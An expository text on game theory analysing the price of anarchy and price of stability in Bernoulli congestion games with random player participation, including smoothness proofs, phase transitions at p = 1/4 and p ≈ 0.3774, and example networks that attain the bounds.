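Constant terms in the cost need no separate condition. With k = 1 and m = 0, the load inequality becomes 1 ≤ λ, which implies bk ≤ λbk + μbm for every b ≥ 0. Multiplying the load inequality by a and adding this inequality gives the smoothness condition for ax + b. At p = 1, the load inequality is k(m + 1) ≤ λk² + μm², which Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

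Any λ and μ that satisfy the load inequality give an upper bound on the PoA. The smallest of these bounds equals the PoA, because Roughgarden's theorem on the best choice of λ and μ holds for every class of cost functions, including the class of costs c^p. We therefore find PoA(p) by minimising λ/(1 − μ) subject to infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of k and m.

### Reducing two unknowns to one

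The load inequality holds automatically when k = 0. For k ≥ 1 we can solve it for λ. Once μ is fixed, the smallest λ that works is the largest value, over all k ≥ 1 and m ≥ 0, of

[k(1 + pm) − μm(1 − p + pm)] / [k(1 − p + pk)].

The lecture by Cominetti (2020), in *Large Routing Games*, then replaces μ with the variable y = μ/(1 − μ), so that 1/(1 − μ) = 1 + y. Dividing the smallest λ by 1 − μ gives the bound as a function of y alone:

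U(y) = sup [(1 + y) · k(1 + pm) − y · m(1 − p + pm)] / [k(1 − p + pk)],

where the supremum again runs over k ≥ 1 and m ≥ 0.

For fixed k and m, the expression inside the supremum is a straight line in y. U is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex. It grows without limit as y approaches 0, because the line for k = 1 starts at height 1 + pm and m can be as large as we like. It also grows without limit as y increases, because one of the lines is 1 + y. U therefore reaches its minimum at some positive y, and that minimum value is PoA(p).

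Four pieces of the envelope determine where that minimum is:

- k = 1 and m = 0 give the line 1 + y;
- k = 1 and m = 1 give the line 1 + p + py;
- k = 1 and m = 2 give the line 1 + 2p − y;
- very large k and m give the curve (1 + y)²/(4y).

The curve comes from setting m = rk and letting k grow. The expression then tends to (1 + y)r − yr², which reaches its maximum of (1 + y)²/(4y) at r = (1 + y)/(2y). The probability p cancels out because a player's own unit of load on a crowded link is negligible compared with the expected load from the others.

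The curve falls as y rises from 0 to 1, and all the minima lie in that interval. Each minimum occurs where a falling piece of the envelope (the curve or the line 1 + 2p − y) crosses a rising piece (the line 1 + y or the line 1 + p + py).

### Why the ratio stays at 4/3

For p up to 1/4, the falling piece is the curve (1 + y)²/(4y) and the rising piece is 1 + y. They cross at y = 1/3, at a height of 4/3. Neither piece depends on p, so the crossing is the same for every p in this range. The corresponding smoothness parameters are λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, the same pair used in the proof of the 4/3 bound for continuous traffic.

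It remains to check that no other line passes above the crossing. With λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, subtract the left side of the load inequality from the right side and multiply by 4. The result is

p(2k − m − 1)² + m(1 − 3p) − p.

If m = 0, this equals p(2k − 1)² − p, which is nonnegative for k ≥ 1. If m ≥ 1 and p ≤ 1/4, the square is at least 0 and m(1 − 3p) is at least 1 − 3p, so the total is at least 1 − 4p, which is also nonnegative. The total is exactly 1 − 4p when k = m = 1, that is, on a link that one player chooses in both profiles. The inequality first fails on such a link, as soon as p exceeds 1/4.

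The worst games have the loads that correspond to the two crossing pieces. At y = 1/3 the ratio r = m/k is 2, so the crowded links carry twice as many players in equilibrium as in the optimum, as the congested link does in Pigou's network. The line 1 + y corresponds to links that one player uses in the optimum and nobody uses in equilibrium. A player who moved to such a link would be alone there, so their cost would not depend on the participation probability.

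The result also applies to games in which every player always travels. Bernoulli games with p = 1/4 are equivalent to ordinary atomic games in which every link has a cost ax + b with b ≥ 3a. The upper bound on the PoA of an atomic game therefore falls from 5/2 to 4/3 if the fixed travel time b on each link is at least three times a, the delay that one player adds there. If b is only known to be at least a, the corresponding probability is 1/2 and the bound is 5/3. A single car usually adds a tiny delay compared with the driving time on an empty road, so for affine costs 4/3 is a more realistic upper bound than 5/2, even when we model drivers individually.

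### How the worst case changes above 1/4

At y = 1/3 the line 1 + p + py has height 1 + 4p/3. This exceeds 4/3 once p is greater than 1/4, so the line now passes above the old crossing and the minimum moves to the point where this line meets the curve. Setting (1 + y)²/(4y) equal to 1 + p + py gives the quadratic equation

(1 − 4p)y² − (2 + 4p)y + 1 = 0,

and the root that matters is

y = 1/[1 + 2p + 2√(p(2 + p))].

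At p = 0.3, for instance, y is about 0.307 and the height of the line is 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.307 ≈ 1.39. Substituting the general root into 1 + p + py gives the middle formula of the theorem.

The two crossing pieces now correspond to crowded links and links that a single player chooses in both profiles. On the crowded links, the ratio of equilibrium load to optimal load is r = 1 + p + √(p(2 + p)), which rises from 2 at p = 1/4 to about 2.32 at p₁. The crowding in the worst equilibria is therefore more uneven than it can be with continuous traffic.

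The authors also had to rule out all other loads here, and they call this range the most technically challenging. They rewrite the difference between the two sides of the inequality as a square plus a term linear in m, and then check m = 0, m = 1, m = 2 and m ≥ 3 separately. Two of the checks, both with k = 1, restrict p. The one for m = 0 requires p ≥ 1/4, and the one for m = 2 requires 8p³ + 4p² ≤ 1, which means p ≤ p₁.

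Above p₁, the line 1 + 2p − y takes over from the curve as the falling piece. It crosses 1 + p + py at y = p/(1 + p), where the height is

1 + p + p²/(1 + p).

The corresponding smoothness parameters are

λ = (1 + 2p + 2p²)/(1 + 2p) and μ = p/(1 + 2p),

which equal 5/3 and 1/3 at p = 1. The cubic equation for p₁ comes from comparing this crossing with the curve. At y = p/(1 + p) the curve has height (1 + 2p)²/[4p(1 + p)], and this is no greater than the height of the crossing exactly when 8p³ + 4p² ≥ 1.

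For k = 1, the expression inside the supremum is a quadratic in m with its peak at m = 3/2, so its largest value over the whole numbers is attained at both m = 1 and m = 2. For k ≥ 3, a calculation with quadratics shows that all the lines pass below the crossing when p ≥ p₁. The case k = 2 needs a separate check because the general estimate is too crude there. The highest line has m = 3 or m = 4, depending on whether p is above or below 1/2. The line for m = 4 stays below the crossing if p is at least about 0.366, and the line for m = 3 if p is at least about 0.309, so both stay below it when p is above p₁.

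The worst games in this range therefore have links that carry one player in the optimum and one or two in equilibrium. These are the loads in the triangle network that reaches 5/2 when everyone travels, and they remain the worst until p falls to 0.3774. Large crowds matter only below that value. Explicit networks with the critical loads reach the bound, or come arbitrarily close to it, at every p.

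The kinks arise because one piece of the envelope replaces another. At p = 1/4, the curve and the lines 1 + y and 1 + p + py all pass through one point, so both rising lines give the same minimum height. As p increases, 1 + p + py moves up while 1 + y stays fixed, so the slope of PoA(p) jumps from 0 to about 1.19. At p₁, the curve meets the lines 1 + p + py and 1 + 2p − y at one point, and the slope jumps from about 1.13 to about 1.47. Cominetti calls these changes "unexpected phase transitions".

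Parts of the graph had already appeared in studies of models without random participation, and *Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* identifies three of these studies. In Piliouras, Nikolova and Shamma (2016), the players on a link are ordered at random, and each player's cost depends on their position. With x players on the link, a player's expected position is 1 + (x − 1)/2, which is also the expected load in a Bernoulli game with p = 1/2, so the PoA is again 5/3. Bilò, Moscardelli and Vinci (2018) considered links that may fail, so each player chooses a fixed number ρ of routes with no links in common. Their bounds agree with PoA(p) at p = 1/ρ. Since ρ must be a whole number, they give only one value between the end of the plateau at p = 1/4 and p = 1/2, at p = 1/3, which is not enough to locate either kink. Kleer and Schäfer (2019) studied players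 and planners who misperceive congestion, and obtained the formula 1 + p + p²/(1 + p) for p from 1/2 to 1. The theorem for Bernoulli games extends that formula down to p₁.

### Players with different probabilities

So far every player has had the same participation probability. If the probabilities p_i differ and p is the largest of them, PoA(p) is still an upper bound on the price of anarchy. The proof splits each player's participation into two independent random draws.

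Player i's participation probability is p_i = p · r_i, where p is the largest participation probability and r_i = p_i/p lies between 0 and 1. Player i first passes a preliminary draw with probability r_i. Each player who passes then enters a second draw, passes it with the common probability p, and travels only if they pass. If p = 0.8, for example, a player with p_i = 0.2 passes the preliminary draw with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 0.8, so they still travel with probability 0.2. The players also remain independent.

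Consider a link on player i's route. Let Y be the number of other players on it who pass the preliminary draw, and let X be the number of those who also pass the second. Once we know Y, the distribution of X is binomial with Y trials and success probability p. By the definition of c^p, the expected value of p · c(1 + X), given Y, is therefore c^p(1 + Y). Multiplying by r_i and averaging over Y gives

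p_i · E[c(1 + X)] = r_i · E[c^p(1 + Y)].

The left side is player i's expected cost on the link in the original game. The right side is the player's expected cost in another Bernoulli game, with link costs c^p and participation probabilities r_i. Every player has the same expected cost in both games under every profile, so the games have the same equilibria, expected social costs and PoA.

The new game still has random participation, but smoothness survives it. Let J be the set of players who pass the preliminary draw. For any fixed J, the players in J face an ordinary atomic game with link costs c^p. That game satisfies the smoothness inequality for every two profiles s and t, with the same λ and μ whatever J is. Multiply the inequality by the probability of J and add over all sets J. The result is

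Σ_i C_i(t_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(t) + μ·C(s),

where the costs are now expected costs in the new game. If s is an equilibrium and t is the ordinary planner's optimum, the usual three lines show that C(s)/C(t) is at most λ/(1 − μ). The profile s need not be an equilibrium for any particular J, because the equilibrium condition enters only after the averaging.

Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder proved in 2019 that smoothness bounds carry over to random participation in this way. Applying their result directly to the original costs gives only the bound 5/2 for every p. Splitting the probabilities first moves the common factor p into the cost functions, which allows the sharper values of λ and μ.

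The games in which every player has probability p are among those in which no player's probability exceeds p. The worst case over the larger class is therefore exactly PoA(p). Raising the limit p admits more games and excludes none, so PoA(p) cannot decrease as p grows. Neither argument relies on affine costs.

A bound that depends only on the largest probability can be very conservative. If a thousand commuters each travel one day in ten, the PoA is at most 4/3. Adding one commuter who travels every day raises the bound to 5/2, although the other thousand behave as before. The theorem does not determine the worst ratio for this mixture, and in the games known to reach 5/2, all players travel with certainty.

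In a single game, the ratio can fall as participation becomes more likely. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning* gives a two-player example in which both players have the same participation probability p. The behaviour it describes occurs with two parallel links whose costs are x and 3/2. A player who joins the other on the first link has an expected cost of 1 + p when active. For p < 1/2 this is less than 3/2, so both choose that link, and their expected social cost is 2p(1 + p). Using different links would cost 5p/2, which is lower if p > 1/4. For p between 1/4 and 1/2, the PoA is therefore 4(1 + p)/5, which rises towards 6/5. For p above 1/2, the pure equilibria put the players on different links, and the ratio drops to 1.

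The drop disappears if players can randomise. For p ≥ 1/2 there is also an equilibrium in which each player chooses the first link with probability 1/(2p). Both links then have an expected cost of 3/2 to an active player, so the expected social cost is 3p and the ratio stays at 6/5. Over all games, PoA(p) has the same value for mixed and correlated equilibria as for pure equilibria, because smoothness bounds hold for all three.

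### Costs that are not affine

By the general theorem, for any family of nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions, the PoA at participation probability p is the smallest λ/(1 − μ) for which the costs c^p satisfy the smoothness condition. An explicit answer requires solving this minimisation problem, and nobody has published a formula in p for polynomial costs of degree 2 or more. Cominetti listed tight bounds for polynomial costs as an open question in 2020, and the later paper on ordinary and prophet planners also leaves it open.

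The difficulty is visible with the cost x². If x players have chosen a link, the expected cost to an active player is

[1 + p(x − 1)]² + p(1 − p)(x − 1),

where the second term is the variance of the load from the others. The smoothness condition then involves cubes of k and m, so the argument that completes a square for affine costs no longer applies. Higher degrees bring in higher moments of the binomial distribution.

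The two ends of the range are better understood. For polynomials of degree at most 2 with nonnegative coefficients, the ratio is 1.626 for continuous traffic. When all players are certain to travel, it is 115/12 ≈ 9.58, which follows from the formula in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Congestion Games* (Aland et al., 2011). The ratio can therefore vary much more than for affine costs, so it would be more useful to know how quickly it falls as p decreases.

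For x², the same envelope method gives the curve 4(1 + y)³/(27y²) from very large loads. This curve crosses the line 1 + y at y ≈ 0.626 and height 1.626, so the ratio is at least 1.626 for every p > 0. The line for k = m = 1 becomes 1 + 3p + 3py, which passes above that crossing once p exceeds about 0.13. If quadratic costs have a plateau like the one at 4/3, it must end at or before p ≈ 0.13, roughly half the value for affine costs. Proving that the plateau exists would require checking the cubic inequality for all other whole numbers k and m.

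## Networks that reach the upper bound

Roughgarden's theorem implies that some networks reach the upper bound or come arbitrarily close to it. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* describes three simple ones: a bypass for p up to 1/4, a roundabout for p between 1/4 and p₁ ≈ 0.3774, and a triangle for larger p.

All three networks have purely linear costs, of the form ax. The PoA for such costs is 1 in continuous traffic, but in Bernoulli games it can be as high as for affine costs. If only one player can use a link with cost x, that player always pays 1 to use it, so the link acts like one with a constant cost.

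### The bypass network

The game has 2k players, who each travel with probability p. Each of the first k players has their own origin and destination, joined by a private link of cost x. These players can instead take a bypass, which consists of a shared link with cost x/(1 + 2kp) and zero-cost links to and from it. The other k players must use the shared link.

An active player on a private link has a cost of 1. On the shared link, even if all 2k players have chosen it, an active player's expected cost is

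[1 + (2k − 1)p]/(1 + 2kp),

which is slightly less than 1. The bypass is therefore strictly better for each of the first k players, whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium has all 2k players on the shared link. Its expected social cost is

2kp · [1 + (2k − 1)p]/(1 + 2kp).

The planner does best to keep the first k players on their private links, which leaves k players on the shared link. This routing costs

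kp + kp · [1 + (k − 1)p]/(1 + 2kp).

Dividing the first cost by the second gives

(4kp + 2 − 2p)/(3kp + 2 − p),

the same ratio as in the Pigou network with random travellers. The bypass network is in effect that network with every cost divided by 1 + 2kp and with k private links in place of the constant one. Its ratio therefore also tends to 4/3 as k grows. With p = 1/4 and k = 100 it is already 1.32.

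The loss disappears if a unit of continuous traffic replaces each player. The shared link then has cost x/(1 + 2k), and a nearly empty private link costs almost nothing, so each private link always carries some traffic. In equilibrium, a fraction 2k/(3k + 1) of each of the first k units (about two thirds when k is large) takes the private link, and this split is also optimal.

### The roundabout network

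For p between 1/4 and p₁, the critical links are crowded links and links with a single player in both equilibrium and optimum. The roundabout network combines both kinds.

The roundabout has n = m + k players, where m and k are whole numbers with m > k ≥ 1. It is a one-way ring of n links, each with cost γx, and after each ring link there is an exit link with cost x. Each player has two routes, which enter the ring at different places. The short route covers k consecutive ring links, the long route covers the other m, and each ends with an exit link. Each player's routes are those of the previous player moved one step around the ring, so every ring link has m players if everyone takes the long route and k if everyone takes the short route. Every exit link has one player in both cases.

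The coefficient γ is chosen to make the long routes an equilibrium:

γ = p/[m(1 − p + pm) − k(1 + pm)].

Suppose that everyone takes the long route. An active player then has an expected cost of

γm(1 − p + pm) + 1.

A player who switches to the short route joins m others on each of k ring links and one other on the exit link, for an expected cost of

γk(1 + pm) + 1 + p.

By the choice of γ, switching reduces the player's cost on the ring by exactly p. It also adds exactly p at the exit, where the player may now meet someone else. The two routes have the same cost, so nobody gains by switching.

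If everyone takes the short route instead, an active player's expected cost is γk(1 − p + pk) + 1. The optimum can cost no more than this routing, so the PoA of the game is at least

[γm(1 − p + pm) + 1]/[γk(1 − p + pk) + 1].

A small roundabout comes close to the upper bound. With p = 0.3, k = 2 and m = 4, the game has six players and γ is about 0.094. An active player's expected cost is about 1.71 if everyone takes the long route and 1.24 if everyone takes the short one. The ratio is 1.38, and the upper bound at p = 0.3 is 1.39.

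To reach the bound in the limit, let k grow while m/k tends to a fixed number z > 1. The ratio then tends to

[(1 + p)z² − z]/(z² − z + p).

Setting the derivative with respect to z equal to zero gives z² − 2(1 + p)z + 1 = 0. The larger root is z = 1 + p + √(p(2 + p)), which is exactly the load ratio on the crowded links in the proof of the upper bound. At this z the limit simplifies to

z/(z − 2p) = [1 + p + √(p(2 + p))]/[1 − p + √(p(2 + p))],

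the middle formula for PoA(p).

### The triangle network

When p > p₁, the critical links carry one player in the optimum and one or two in equilibrium, so a large ring is unnecessary. The smallest roundabout, with k = 1 and m = 2, has three players and coefficient γ = p. It is the triangle network, up to the numbering of the links.

In the triangle, links h₁, h₂ and h₃ have cost px, links g₁, g₂ and g₃ have cost x, and all other links are free. Player i's short route uses h_i and g_i. The long route uses the other two h links and then g_(i+1) (g₁ for player 3).

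If all three players take their long routes, each h link has two players and each g link has one. An active player's expected cost is

2p(1 + p) + 1 = 1 + 2p + 2p².

A player who switches to the short route finds two others on h_i and one other on g_i, for an expected cost of

p(1 + 2p) + (1 + p) = 1 + 2p + 2p².

The costs are equal, so the long routes are an equilibrium. If everyone takes the short route, no two players share a link and an active player's cost is p + 1. No route can ever cost an active player less than this, so the short routes are optimal. The ratio is

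(1 + 2p + 2p²)/(1 + p) = 1 + p + p²/(1 + p),

which is the formula for PoA(p) from p₁ to 1. Three players therefore reach the bound exactly throughout this range.

At p = 1/2, the h links have cost x/2. On the long routes, an active player expects a load of 1.5 on each of two h links and 1 on the g link, for a cost of 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5. Switching to the short route would give an expected load of 2 on the h link and 1.5 on the g link, for the same cost of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the long routes are an equilibrium. On average 1.5 players travel, so the expected social cost is 3.75. If everyone takes the short routes instead, each active player's expected cost is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the expected social cost is 2.25. The ratio is 3.75/2.25 = 5/3.

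The bound does not depend on the exact tie between the two routes. If the h links have cost cx, the long routes are an equilibrium whenever c is at most p, and the ratio is

[1 + 2c(1 + p)]/(1 + c).

This increases with c, so c = p is the worst choice. With p = 1/2 and c = 0.49, a player who leaves the long route is strictly worse off, and the ratio is still 1.66.

The condition c ≤ p also means that a triangle designed for one participation probability may lose its bad equilibrium at a lower one. If all six links have cost x, the ratio is 5/2 when p = 1, but the long routes are not an equilibrium for any p < 1. To keep the bad equilibrium, the cost of the h links must decrease as p falls.

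The table compares the three constructions at several probabilities. The largest value in each row is PoA(p).

| Participation probability p | Bypass, limit for large k | Roundabout, limit for large k | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.3774 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 2.50 |

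### Players with the same origin and destination

In all three networks, players have different origins and destinations. When n players who are certain to participate all make the same trip, the ratio is at most (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's bound for players with identical strategies. The ratio is lower on parallel links, and for more than a decade nobody knew whether any road network could attain the bound. In *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, Correa, de Jong and colleagues constructed a network that does, again with purely linear costs.

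*Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) adapts this network to a model of misperceived congestion. If the players and the planner all give weight p to the load from others, the costs equal those of a Bernoulli game with participation probability p, up to a common factor.

The network has n separate paths from the common origin to the common destination, each with 2n − 1 links. The first and last links of a path have cost (1 + p)x. The links in the middle alternate between costs px and x, starting and ending with px. After each link with cost px, a free link leads back to the start of the corresponding link on a neighbouring path.

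If each player takes a different path from end to end, an active player's cost is n(1 + p) + p. In the bad equilibrium, after each link with cost px, players go back along the free link, travel the corresponding link on the neighbouring path, and continue from there. Two players use every link with cost px and one player uses each remaining costly link, so an active player's expected cost is n(1 + 2p + 2p²) − 2p².

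A player who left the zigzag and went straight would avoid the second pass at each stage, but would use links that more of the other players have chosen. In the middle of the network, a stage costs 2p(1 + p) + 1 for a player who zigzags and p(1 + 2p) + (1 + p) for one who goes straight. These are the two costs from the triangle, and they are equal.

The ratio is

[n(1 + 2p + 2p²) − 2p²]/[n(1 + p) + p],

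which tends to the triangle's ratio as n grows. At p = 1 it equals (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), as Correa and colleagues found. At p = 1/2 it is 1.58 for ten players and approaches 5/3. For p ≥ p₁, giving everyone the same origin and destination therefore does not lower the worst-case ratio, although it takes many players to approach it.

### Equal expected demand, different ratios

The expected number of travellers, which a planner can estimate from traffic counts, does not determine the loss from selfish routing. Replacing players who are certain to participate with a larger number who may not can raise or lower the ratio that measures this loss.

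In the triangle where all six links have cost x, three players who always travel can reach a ratio of 5/2. If there are instead two players in each position, each travelling with probability 1/2, the expected number of travellers is still three, but the ratio for six such players cannot exceed 5/3 on any network with affine costs. In this triangle, the bad equilibrium, in which everyone takes the long route, is no longer an equilibrium. An active player would expect a load of 2.5 on each of two h links and 1.5 on the g link, for a cost of 6.5, and switching to the short route would lower this to 3 + 2 = 5.

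The comparison is reversed on two parallel links with costs x and 5/2. Two players who are certain to participate both choose the first link, where each has a cost of 2, for a total of 4. A planner would put one player on each link, for a total of 1 + 5/2 = 7/2, so the ratio is 8/7.

Now suppose four players replace these two, and each travels with probability 1/2. If all four choose the first link, an active player's expected cost there is 1 + 3/2 = 5/2. The other link costs the same, so this profile is an equilibrium. Its expected social cost is 2 × 5/2 = 5. The planner would assign two players to each link. An active player's expected cost would then be 3/2 on the first link and 5/2 on the second. On average one player travels on each link, so the expected social cost is 4. The ratio is 5/4, which is higher than 8/7 even though the expected demand is the same.

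The ratio rises because active players expect to meet more others when participation is uncertain. If two players are certain to use the first link, each meets one other and adds 1 to the other's cost. If four players each use it with probability 1/2, an active player expects to meet 1.5 others and adds an expected 1.5 to their total cost. When n players each use a link with probability p and the expected demand np is fixed, the expected number of others an active player meets, np − p, increases as p falls.

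## The price of stability under random participation

In the triangle network, the optimal short routes are also an equilibrium, because switching to the long route would add 2p(1 + p) to an active player's cost. The price of stability (PoS) of this game is therefore 1, even though its price of anarchy is the highest possible for p ≥ p₁, and the worst-case PoS must come from other games.

Cominetti and colleagues obtained the exact value of PoS(p) for affine costs by combining their own results with a theorem of Kleer and Schäfer:

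PoS(p) = 4/3 for 0 < p ≤ 1/4;

PoS(p) = 1 + √(p/(2 + p)) for 1/4 ≤ p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 this is 1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.577, the value for known demand.

| Participation probability p | PoS(p) | PoA(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 0.3774 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.52 | 2.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.50 |

When players are occasionally absent, the guarantee for the worst equilibrium improves much more than the guarantee for the best equilibrium. As p falls from 1 to 0.9, PoA(p) drops by 0.17 and PoS(p) by only 0.02.

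For p up to 1/4, PoS(p) equals PoA(p), which is 4/3. PoS(p) cannot exceed PoA(p), and the bypass network, which has only one equilibrium, comes arbitrarily close to 4/3. Above 1/4, the roundabout and the triangle raise PoA(p), but they do not raise PoS(p) because in both networks taking the short routes is a second, lower-cost equilibrium.

### Two weights for other people's traffic

The formula for p ≥ 1/4 comes from a model without randomness. Kleer and Schäfer studied atomic games in which players may misjudge congestion. On a link with x players, each player counts their own load as 1 and every other player's as ρ, so the perceived cost is c(1 + ρ(x − 1)). These perceived costs determine which profiles are equilibria. The planner uses a different weight, σ, and computes the link's social cost as x · c(1 + σ(x − 1)).

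Random participation with affine costs is the case ρ = σ = p, because an active player on a link chosen by x players expects a load of 1 + p(x − 1).

For general weights, Kleer and Schäfer proved that the PoS is

[√(σ(σ + 2)) + σ]/[√(σ(σ + 2)) + ρ − σ],

provided that ρ lies between 2σ/[1 + σ + √(σ(σ + 2))] and 2σ. Setting ρ = σ = p gives 1 + √(p/(2 + p)), and the lower limit on ρ becomes p ≥ 1/4.

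The PoS is 1 at the upper limit, ρ = 2σ. A player who gives others twice the planner's weight perceives a cost of 1 + 2σ(x − 1) on a link with cost x. This is the player's true cost, 1 + σ(x − 1), plus the delay σ(x − 1) that the player causes others, so the optimum is an equilibrium. Under random participation, players give others only half this weight, whatever p is.

Changing ρ alone can move the PoA and PoS in opposite directions. If σ stays at 1 and refundable tolls reduce ρ from 1 to about 0.625, the PoA falls from 2.5 to 2.155, but the PoS rises from 1.577 to 2.013. When the participation probability falls, both weights fall together, and neither ratio rises.

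### Combining two inequalities

The proof bounds the cost of one equilibrium, the profile s with the lowest potential, by comparing it with an optimal profile t. As before, m players choose a given link in s and k players choose it in t.

It is enough to consider links with cost x. A coefficient a multiplies a link's contributions to the social cost and the potential by the same factor, and a constant cost b is equivalent to a set of private links with cost bx, one for each player. After dividing all costs by p, a link contributes m(1 − p + pm) to the social cost of s and (pm² + (2 − p)m)/2 to its potential.

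No player gains by switching from s to their route in t. Adding up over players gives the equilibrium inequality,

Σ_e m(1 − p + pm) ≤ Σ_e k(1 + pm).

Because s has the lowest potential, we also have the potential inequality,

Σ_e [pm² + (2 − p)m] ≤ Σ_e [pk² + (2 − p)k].

As with known demand, the potential inequality alone gives a PoS of at most 2. To improve on this, Kleer and Schäfer combined the two inequalities, as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had done. Suppose we want to prove that C(s) ≤ K·C(t). Multiply the equilibrium inequality by (K − 1)/p and the potential inequality by

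γ = [1 − (1 − p)K]/(2p),

and add them. The desired bound follows if, on every link, the combined right side minus the combined left side is at most K·k(1 − p + pk) − m(1 − p + pm). With A = (1 + p)K − 1, this condition simplifies to

A·k(k − 1) + (A − 2p)·m(m − 1) − 2(K − 1)·m(k − 1) ≥ 0.

Very large loads determine the smallest possible K. If m = rk and k grows, the condition becomes

A + (A − 2p)r² − 2(K − 1)r ≥ 0.

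This quadratic in r is never negative if A − 2p > 0 and A(A − 2p) ≥ (K − 1)². Substituting for A reduces the second requirement to (K − 1)² ≥ p/(2 + p), so the smallest K is 1 + √(p/(2 + p)), which also meets the first requirement. Kleer and Schäfer proved an equivalent inequality for all whole numbers, so smaller loads do not increase K.

The formula starts at p = 1/4 because the proof needs the weight γ to be nonnegative. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number would reverse it. At p = 1/4, K = 4/3 and γ = 0, so the proof uses only the equilibrium inequality. That inequality holds for every equilibrium, so the proof also bounds the PoA. For smaller p, γ would be negative, and the formula is too low. At p = 0.1 it gives 1.22, while the bypass network approaches 1.33. Above 1/4, γ is positive and rises to 0.28 at p = 1/2 and 0.5 at p = 1. The bound then no longer covers equilibria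 with a high potential, such as the long routes in the triangle.

The bound also holds when players have different participation probabilities and p is the largest of them, because we can split each player's participation into two draws, as in the proof for the PoA.

### Games whose only equilibrium is bad

To show that no smaller bound is possible, Kleer and Schäfer adapted a construction from *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008). It resembles the bypass network. F fixed players always use one shared link with cost x. Each of N flexible players has a selfish strategy that includes the shared link and a cooperative strategy that replaces it with a private link.

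The construction adds a set of pair links with cost x/2. For every ordered pair of flexible players i and j, one link belongs to i's selfish strategy and to j's cooperative strategy. If all flexible players are selfish, or all are cooperative, every pair link has exactly one user. A player who cooperates while the others are selfish shares every pair link they use with another player.

The private links have cost αx, where

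α = 1 + p(N/2 + F − 1/2).

With this α, a player's two strategies have the same expected cost, no matter how many other players are selfish. Raising α slightly makes the selfish strategy strictly better in every case, so the game has only one equilibrium.

When p = 1/2 and there are ten flexible players and six fixed ones, α = 6.25. If everyone is selfish, all 16 players use the shared link, and an active player expects a load of 8.5 on it. An active flexible player also has a cost of 1/2 on each of nine pair links, for a total of 13. A flexible player who cooperated alone would have a cost of 6.25 on the private link and 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 on the pair links, which is also 13 in total. If all flexible players cooperate, the cost to an active one is only 6.25 + 4.5 = 10.75, and the cost to an active fixed player falls from 8.5 to 3.5. The ratio of the two expected social costs is 181/128.5 ≈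 1.41, and the upper bound at p = 1/2 is 1.447.

As N grows, the ratio approaches the upper bound if F/N tends to √(1/4 + 1/(2p)) − 1/2. This limit is about 0.37 fixed players for each flexible one at p = 1, 0.62 at p = 1/2 and exactly 1 at p = 1/4. Unlike PoA(p), PoS(p) has no kink at p₁ because the shared link is always crowded.

The pair links also explain the kink at 1/4. Suppose each has cost βx, with β at most 1/2. They add β(N − 1) to a flexible player's cost in both outcomes. They also discourage cooperation, because a player who cooperates alone meets each selfish player with probability p. The private link's cost can therefore be lower by pβ(N − 1) without giving anyone a reason to switch to it. Overall, the pair links add β(N − 1) to a flexible player's equilibrium cost and (1 − p)β(N − 1) to the cost under cooperation. The ratio of these additions is 1/(1 − p), which exceeds 4/3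 exactly when p > 1/4. When p < 1/4, adding pair links to the bypass network lowers its ratio of equilibrium cost to cooperative cost.

The construction needs players with different strategy sets. For players who share an origin and a destination and are certain to travel, Kleer and Schäfer proved that the PoS is at most 4/3 when costs are linear. Their argument also works for affine costs, and therefore for Bernoulli games with any common probability p. Pigou's network with random travellers comes arbitrarily close to this bound, so the PoS for a common origin and destination is 4/3 for every p > 0, even though the PoA for such networks still rises to 5/2.

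### Players who spread over several routes

*Uniform Mixed Equilibria in Network Congestion Games with Link Failures* (Bilò, Moscardelli and Vinci, 2018) obtains some of the same values from a different model, in which everyone travels but an adversary may disable links. The adversary knows the probability with which a player chooses each route, but not the route the player takes. To minimise the chance of failure, the player finds as many routes as possible that share no links and chooses among them with equal probability.

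If each player chooses uniformly at random among q such routes, the player uses any given link of those routes with probability 1/q. Players choose independently, so the load on each link has the same distribution as in a Bernoulli game with p = 1/q. The joint distribution across links differs, because a player always uses exactly one of the q routes, whereas a Bernoulli player uses either the whole chosen route or none of it. This does not affect expected costs, which add up link by link. We can therefore treat the union of the q routes as a single strategy in a Bernoulli game.

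With this substitution, 1 + √(p/(2 + p)) becomes 1 + 1/√(2q + 1). Bilò and colleagues proved that the PoS equals this value for q up to 3, which gives 1.577 for one route, 1.447 for two and 1.378 for three. For four or more routes, both the PoS and the PoA are 4/3, and parallel links are enough to approach this value.

The plateau depends on players having equal amounts of traffic. If the amounts can differ, the PoA is still 1.64 with four routes and 1.56 with five, and it approaches 4/3 only as q grows.

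### When more users make a link cheaper

Random participation has a different effect when players share costs. In a network design game, users of a link split its fixed building cost equally, so each additional user lowers the others' shares. With n players and known demand, the PoS is at most H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows logarithmically in n. *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (2016) describes logarithmic growth as unavoidable in directed networks. In congestion games with affine costs, by contrast, the PoS is at most 1.577 for any number of players.

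The difference comes from the potential. A link with building cost c and n users contributes c to the social cost but c·H_n to the potential. The potential can therefore be as large as H_n times the social cost, whereas with affine congestion costs it is between half the social cost and the full social cost.

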